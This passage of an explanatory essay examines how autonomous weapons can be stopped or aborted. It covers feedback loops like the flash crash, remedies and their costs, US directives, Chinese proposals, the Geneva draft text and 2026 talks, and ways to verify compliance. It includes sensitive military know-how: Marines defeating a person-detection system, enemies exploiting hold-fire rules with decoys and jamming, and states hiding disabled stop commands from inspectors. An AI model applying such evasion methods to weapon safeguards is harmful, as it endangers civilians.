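Two systems can also make each other escalate when neither has a fault. In a harmless example from 2011, two Amazon sellers' pricing systems drove up the price of *The Making of a Fly*, a biology book. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed that one seller's price was always 0.9983 times the other's, while the other's was about 1.27 times the first's. Each full round of updates therefore raised both prices by nearly 27%. One copy reached $23.7 million before somebody intervened.

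Opposing weapons could get into a similar loop. Suppose one navy's drone boats aim a targeting radar at any vessel that comes within 5 km, and another navy's boats fire if such a radar locks on to them. If a current carries a boat from each navy within 5 km of the other, one locks on and the other fires, though neither navy told its boats to start a fight. Each navy could have tested its own boats together for years without finding the problem, because the loop occurs only when both sets of rules are in play. The ICRC lists unforeseen interactions with other weapons, including the enemy's, among the dangers of autonomous weapons in war.

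Scharre compares this danger with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. According to the regulators' report, an investment firm was using a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and began rapidly reselling them to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

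The Chicago exchange's computers then automatically paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and the contracts' price began to recover. Regulators later introduced automatic halts for individual shares. These halts resemble a weapon's abort criteria, and they work without anyone first having to understand the cause. They can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 such halts in American markets made it harder for traders to price funds containing the halted shares.

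The comparison helps explain how fast, automatic systems can interact, but it does not apply to stopping them. An exchange can halt all traders at once, so no trader loses by being the only one to stop. As Scharre points out, war has no referee who can do this. A navy that pauses its own boats cannot make the enemy pause too, and could lose its boats as a result. Exchanges could also cancel thousands of the worst trades after the flash crash, but nobody can undo an attack that has killed people.

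Regulators also had trading records, which let them work out afterwards what had happened. Opposing navies keep their rules secret, so each might reasonably conclude that the other had attacked deliberately. The first exchange of fire could therefore lead to more fighting even after both groups of boats had stopped.

One side can still break a loop without a referee. If either bookseller had set a maximum price, both prices would have stopped rising. A navy could similarly make its boats hold fire after two shots unless a person authorises more, but it would have to accept the risk that the attack was real. Peacetime agreements can also remove some triggers. In a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union barred their ships from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships.

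### Remedies and their costs

Defenders of preset controls can reply that many of these failures come from using the weapons too broadly. Current practice gives this argument some support. The ICRC says that armed forces generally use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where civilians are absent or kept out. Boulanin and colleagues recommend limits on targets, time and area to make the weapons' effects more predictable.

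Narrow missions are the best protection against outdated information. If the invented munition searched a quarter of its area for half an hour, and arrivals were spread evenly over the square, the chance of an arrival during the search would fall from 18% to about 1.2%. The munition would also encounter fewer unfamiliar situations. However, the force would need 16 such missions to search the whole square for two hours, with a new check before each one. A mobile radar could also leave the smaller area within ten minutes. Narrow missions would not remove shared software faults or the danger of ditching in the wrong place.

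Wider margins help when people or vehicles move unexpectedly. In San Francisco, the Cruise car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian crossed its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. It could instead have allowed for everywhere she might go, including back the way she had come. A vehicle moving at 15 metres a second can travel 225 metres during the munition's 15-second dive. To be sure that no vehicle comes within 100 metres of the radar before impact, the munition should not begin its dive if one is within 325 metres of the radar.

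That rule requires no guess about where drivers are going. But the munition could rarely attack a radar near a busy road, and an enemy who learned the rule would put radars there. No distance setting would protect a family inside a house if the camera cannot see them.

Testing against people who are trying to defeat the weapon is the best way to find missing rules. If a situation arises once in 1,000 missions, 100 ordinary trials have less than a 10% chance of including it, but a team of adversaries can look for it deliberately. Scharre describes such a trial in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had Marines walk around a system for several days to train it to detect people. It then asked eight Marines to approach the system undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir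 tree.

Such tests take time and money, and they may reveal a weapon's weaknesses to the enemy. They also don't replace experience against a real opponent. According to Chomsky, Anduril said that electronic warfare in Ukraine cut many drones' effective hit rates to 10–15%, that its own Altius and Ghost drones had struggled early in the conflict, and that it later redesigned Ghost substantially. The company responded well, but its drones' early trouble suggests that nobody had learned enough from tests before the war. An enemy can change tactics again after each redesign. Testers also can't rule out a loop of reactions between opposing weapons unless they know how the enemy's weapons react.

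Holding fire by default is the most general remedy, because the weapon can do it whenever a reading is missing, contradictory or unfamiliar. It can also interrupt a loop with an enemy system. But an enemy who discovers which conditions make the weapon hold fire will try to create them, with decoys as well as jamming. The default also has no effect if the monitor does not detect the problem. Nor does it determine how the weapon should move, and even an idle boat can cause a collision.

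The hypothetical munition should hold fire in doubtful cases, since the result is usually a missed radar or a wasted flight. For a warship's close-in gun, however, holding fire as a fallback can itself cause harm.

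## What states require and what they dispute

A rule that made every autonomous weapon hold fire in doubtful cases would suit the invented munition but could get a warship's crew killed. Most of the rules states have written or proposed are general enough to cover both the munition and the warship, and much of the dispute is about what those rules require.

### The American rule on unfinished attacks

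Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, covers what a weapon must do if it cannot finish an attack as its users intended. The 2012 version required a weapon to complete its engagements within the intended timeframe, or else terminate them or seek more input from an operator before continuing. The 2023 version extended this rule from time alone to include the geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints".

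Suppose a lorry-mounted radar leaves the invented munition's square during the 15-second dive. Under the 2012 wording, the munition could follow it as long as it struck within the two hours. Under the 2023 wording, it must break off or get an operator's input before continuing. The 2023 wording also replaced "seek" with "obtain", closing a possible loophole for a weapon that requested input but got no answer.

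The 2023 directive also loosened the rule. The 2012 directive said that testing, training and doctrine "will ensure" that weapons behave this way, whereas the 2023 directive says only that they will provide "sufficient confidence". The new wording is more realistic, because testing cannot guarantee how a weapon will behave in war. But the directive does not define how much confidence is sufficient, and it gives no figures for the minimum thresholds of risk and reliability that the Pentagon's research chief is responsible for overseeing.

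The rule would not stop the attack if a bus pulled up beside a radar inside the square during the two hours, because the munition could still finish the attack as planned. A commander could add "no vehicle within 100 metres" to the operational constraints, but the munition would then need a monitor that can detect vehicles.

Both versions require clear procedures for operators to activate and deactivate a system's functions. Neither requires those procedures to work at a distance or fast enough to stop an attack. A munition could arguably comply even if its only off switch is on its casing, where nobody can reach it after launch. The 2023 version also calls for a better interface, for example one that shows which actions operators must perform and which the system will perform itself. If Scharre's account of the lost F/A-18 is right, the Patriot operator needed that information before bringing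 the battery to "ready".

An official quoted by the Department of Defense called the 2023 update to its directive "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch (2023) also found no radical change but considered the directive an inadequate response to the risks.

### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the order to update the directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September. No revision appears to have become public by late November, though officials could have issued one without publishing it. In April they revised the military's targeting doctrine without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

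That doctrine describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If this happens, people will depend much more on being able to abort. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The statement is about AI, so it does not necessarily cover an older automatic gun such as the Phalanx.

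The June order gives some idea of what a revision might contain. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". It also wants contracts or other means to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable an AI system that American forces depend on. The government would therefore keep the ability to stop its systems but deny suppliers the kind of switch that SpaceX used against Russian drones. Suppliers' restrictions had caused a conflict earlier in the year. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the AI company Anthropic, which had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

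A policy of switching off misbehaving systems is worth little without people to apply it and to watch for misbehaviour. In October 2026 the congressional audit office, GAO, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the ten projects did not know whether their projects would be continuously monitored after deployment, which the department's guidelines encourage. The office that helps teach those guidelines had filled three of its ten positions. Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons.

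### Promises to switch off misbehaving systems

The Pentagon adopted its ethical principles for AI in February 2020 and now includes them in the directive. It commits in the "Governable" principle to building AI with the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior".

NATO adopted similar principles in October 2021 and revised them in July 2024, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The United States then included the idea in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, which is not legally binding.

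The wording became weaker as others adopted it. The American principle requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system. NATO's principles and the declaration call for the ability to respond to unintended behaviour, and mention disengaging or deactivating the system as examples. Under this weaker wording, a state could claim to comply even if all it could do was warn its own troops to take cover.

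All three also apply only when the system does something its designers did not intend. If the invented munition dives at a genuine enemy radar while a bus stops beside it, the munition is working as designed. The Patriot computer that classified the British Tornado as a missile applied its criteria correctly, but they were too broad. In both cases people need to stop the weapon even though nothing has malfunctioned. A better commitment would cover any attack that an operator has reason to stop.

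### China's termination test

China uses the lack of a way to stop a weapon to help define which weapons states should ban. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, it listed five features of the weapons it had in mind:

- enough explosive or other means to kill
- no human intervention or control during the whole task
- no way to terminate the weapon once it has started
- killing regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target
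- an ability to learn from its surroundings and expand its functions beyond what people expect

A second Chinese paper, from 2022, called weapons with these features "unacceptable". It described acceptable autonomous weapons as ones that stay under human control and that people can suspend at any time.

On the natural reading, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five features, and no autonomous weapon described so far does. The Harpy attacks only radars and does not learn. CAPTOR had no human oversight after activation, but it could tell a submarine from a surface ship. Armies have little reason to want a weapon that they cannot stop, that attacks anything and that changes unpredictably. China could therefore support a ban on such weapons without giving up any that it might plausibly use.

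On this reading, any working stop command, however slow, would also take a weapon out of the banned class. It is unclear whether a timer would do the same, or whether a weapon counts as impossible to terminate while an enemy is jamming its link.

Some weapons belong to neither class. If the hypothetical munition had a two-hour timer but no radio, it would not be unacceptable, because it attacks only radars, but it would not be acceptable either, because nobody could suspend it during the search. The papers do not say what states should do about such weapons, which raise the hardest questions about aborts.

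The test would be much stricter if one feature were enough for a ban. It would ban CAPTOR, a mine that nobody could recall but that put few civilians at risk. That would be too broad, so a useful test would have to combine the impossibility of termination with another condition, such as the presence of civilians.

### The "and/or" in the Geneva draft

The UN expert group in Geneva tried to write a measure that would apply to all autonomous weapons. Its draft of 18 December 2025, the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), calls on states to ensure that these weapons allow deactivation "in a timely manner and/or" contain a mechanism for self-destruction, self-neutralisation or self-deactivation.

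The "and/or" means a weapon needs only one of the two. The table applies this to different versions of the invented munition, supposing a ceasefire began 20 minutes into its search.

| Version of the munition | Does it meet the clause? | What happens after the ceasefire |
|---|---|---|
| Stop command, no timer | Yes, if the command is "timely" | An operator can disable it if the link works |
| Stop command and self-destruct timer | Yes | An operator can disable it, and the timer ends the search if the link fails |
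| Self-destruct timer, no link | Yes | It can attack for another 100 minutes |
| Single-use battery, no link and no timer | Probably | It can attack until the battery runs out |

In the third version, a timer can take the place of a human abort. Both make the munition unable to attack, but the timer's makers decide in advance when that happens, before anyone knows about the ceasefire. The fourth version refers to self-deactivation, which the draft does not define. If the term means the same as in the existing treaty on mines, a munition with a disposable battery might satisfy the clause without any added parts.

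One reasonable argument for giving states the choice is that a radio command to abort would have been of little use with some weapons, such as CAPTOR in deep water or the CBU-105, whose small munitions strike within seconds of release. If the clause required a human abort for every weapon, states would have to ban such systems or ignore the clause.

The ICRC's position would keep that flexibility but put human supervision and timely deactivation first, and would turn to self-destruction or self-neutralisation only for weapons that do not allow supervision and deactivation. The draft names the same mechanisms but presents them as equal alternatives. If the draft followed the ICRC's order, a force would have to explain why its munition had no stop command before it could rely on a timer.

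"Timely" is also vague, because the draft sets no time limit and does not specify what the deactivation has to be in time for. A command that takes 30 seconds to reach the munition is fast enough for a ceasefire, provided the munition isn't about to dive, but too slow to stop a 15-second dive once it has begun. A state could still call the command timely because it would work during most of the search. The draft also does not specify who or what must do the deactivating, so a weapon's own monitor might count.

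No single number would suit every weapon, but negotiators could define "timely" relative to the length of the attack. For example, they could require an operator's command to stop the strike in less than half the time from target selection to impact. For the invented munition, that limit would be seven and a half seconds. Its command delay of half a second and pull-out of three seconds would meet it, and the operator would have the rest of the dive to see the problem and decide.

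The clause on deactivation is also weaker than others in the draft, because it belongs to a list of measures that states "should" take. By contrast, the draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of armed conflict requires in the circumstances. This prohibition could do more than the deactivation clause to require that a human can abort an attack. If the only way to limit the munition's effects over an inhabited square is to let someone call it off, using it there without a communications link would break the rule.

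Under the same list, states should limit the types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements, and ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention. A timer is a better substitute for an abort when these limits are narrow. For example, operators would rarely receive news that calls for an abort during a ten-minute search of an empty coast.

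### The text adopted in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, at the end of its last session. Its paragraph 36 contains the equivalent list of measures. The clause discussed above comes from the December draft, and the adopted wording may differ.

Some evidence suggests that a measure on deactivation survived until late in the talks. In a statement dated 4 September, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked delegates to retain the ability to "deactivate or neutralize" a weapon, along with assurances that only a human could change its targets and mission parameters. Turkey referred to the part about mission parameters as 36D in its closing statement, according to a United Nations transcript. In the December list, item C covered mission parameters and item D covered deactivation, so the group had apparently reordered the list or added an item.

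Human Rights Watch reports that the final version dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The final version also refers only to humanitarian law, while earlier versions referred to international law in general. The organisation blames Russia and the United States, among others, for demanding changes that weakened provisions most delegations had supported.

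The December draft had required states to take its prohibitions and measures into account in the "design, development, and use" of these weapons. Dropping design and development matters most for aborts, because an operator can't add a receiver or a separate fuze lock after launch. A rule that covers only use can still forbid commanders to launch munitions without these features, but it puts less pressure on the people who decide whether to build them in. States that already have munitions without them would also have a strong reason to interpret the rule loosely.

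Delegations disagreed about what the consensus meant. Turkey described the report as a technical reference and said that its references to human control and judgement did not create legal standards beyond existing humanitarian law or require constant direct control. Turkey also said that the report did not rule out autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a person had authorised beforehand. On this reading, the invented munition could search its square unsupervised because people had set the square's boundaries in advance.

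In a United Nations transcript, another delegation wanted to keep the concept of human control because it helps establish who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon violates the law. The delegation preferred the original paragraph 36 but accepted the revision with Ireland's proposed change.

Russia has argued in its papers for the talks that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that each state should decide what forms of human control to use. The United States has also resisted a general requirement for human control, a position Paul Ney took as the Pentagon's general counsel. But the American directive requires a weapon that exceeds its limits to terminate the engagement or obtain operator input. The United States therefore accepts such a rule for its own forces while opposing a treaty that would bind all states.

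### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which met in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November. Campaigners wanted negotiations to start quickly. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations, including Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots coalition, asked states for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

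Support for negotiations was growing. Before the September session, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the convention that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Human Rights Watch counted 70 by the end of the session, a majority of the parties. In October, according to the ICRC, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee approved a resolution that called for negotiating an instrument. But the convention works by consensus, so a majority cannot outvote the states that object.

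The conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). A binding protocol is still possible. The conference's president said it settled on "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Under that wording, states could spend the two years on a text and then decide that it is only guidance.

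Reports agree that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report citing the *Guardian*, adds that Russia obstructed stricter limits by dragging out the talks, while more than 100 states favoured a treaty. Ukraine, which relies heavily on drones that can finish an attack without a communications link, was among the states that supported or were open to a protocol.

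Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity. It still wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. Stop Killer Robots criticised the mandate as "watered-down". According to Anews, it wants a ban that also covers weapons that people cannot meaningfully control.

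As Nakamitsu points out, states had never before agreed to develop an instrument on these weapons, despite more than a decade of talks. The mandate does not settle any of the problems with the deactivation clause, but states can use the next two years to replace "and/or" and define "timely". Both changes would be useful even in a non-binding text, because armed forces could adopt them as design standards.

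### What inspectors could check

A binding rule would raise the question of how states could verify each other's compliance. The December draft asks each state to review the legality of its own weapons and of significant modifications to them, and to exchange practices voluntarily. It has no provision for inspections, so parties would have to rely on each other's assurances.

Foreign inspectors could fairly easily check that a munition has a radio receiver, a self-destruct charge or a separate circuit that locks the fuze. But a receiver proves only that the munition can receive a command, not that its software will obey one. A version of the munition that waits for an operator's approval could look identical to one that attacks without it, because the difference may be a single setting.

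Inspectors could also test the stop command, with the same 300 or so trials that engineers would need for a self-destruct mechanism. They could time each stop and compare it with an agreed limit. The results would apply only to the software installed at the time, though, and the owner could load another version the next day.

Inspectors could detect such a change with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the whole of a program. Any alteration to the program would almost certainly change the code, so inspectors could record it on one visit and compare it on the next. They would have to read the munition's memory directly, since altered software could output the old code.

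Ordinary updates would change the code too. An American instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 tells the Pentagon's branches to run automated systems that continuously build and deliver software, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. If ten types of weapon were each updated weekly, there would be 520 new versions a year. Most would probably have nothing to do with aborts, but inspectors would have to check each one to be sure.

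A state can check its own updates more easily. The 2012 directive required testers to rerun software tests after changes to check that critical safety features still worked. The 2023 version also requires tests of changes, and senior officials must reapprove a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those approved before. The September instruction requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must also keep records of the AI models and versions they use. These controls are sensible, but they don't give other states a right to see the results.

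Inspecting a random sample would save work. If a state has secretly disabled the stop command in 100 of its 1,000 munitions, inspectors who examine 30 at random have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 100. But sampling cannot detect later changes, so a state that can update all 1,000 munitions overnight can pass every peacetime inspection and remove the command just before a war.

The most promising approach is to put the stop function in a part that is hard to change. A small separate circuit with its program in read-only memory could lock the fuze unless it holds a valid authorisation. Inspectors could check and seal this circuit while engineers continued to update the targeting software. To cheat, the state would have to open the munitions and replace 1,000 circuits, which would take time and break the seals.

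The same permanence would make the circuit harder to repair, because engineers who found a flaw would also have to open every munition. States might refuse to show the circuit to rivals in any case, because details of how it receives a command could help an enemy jam or forge one. Having a neutral body do the inspections could reduce this risk, though states would still have to trust its staff.

During an attack, a munition could record the time of each command, the state of its link and its software version, which could help investigators if something goes wrong. The December draft would require states to have effective internal procedures for investigating possible violations, but would not require them to share such records with anyone else. Self-destruction would destroy the record along with the munition. A munition with a working downlink could send the record first, but one that relied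 on a timer because it had no link could not.
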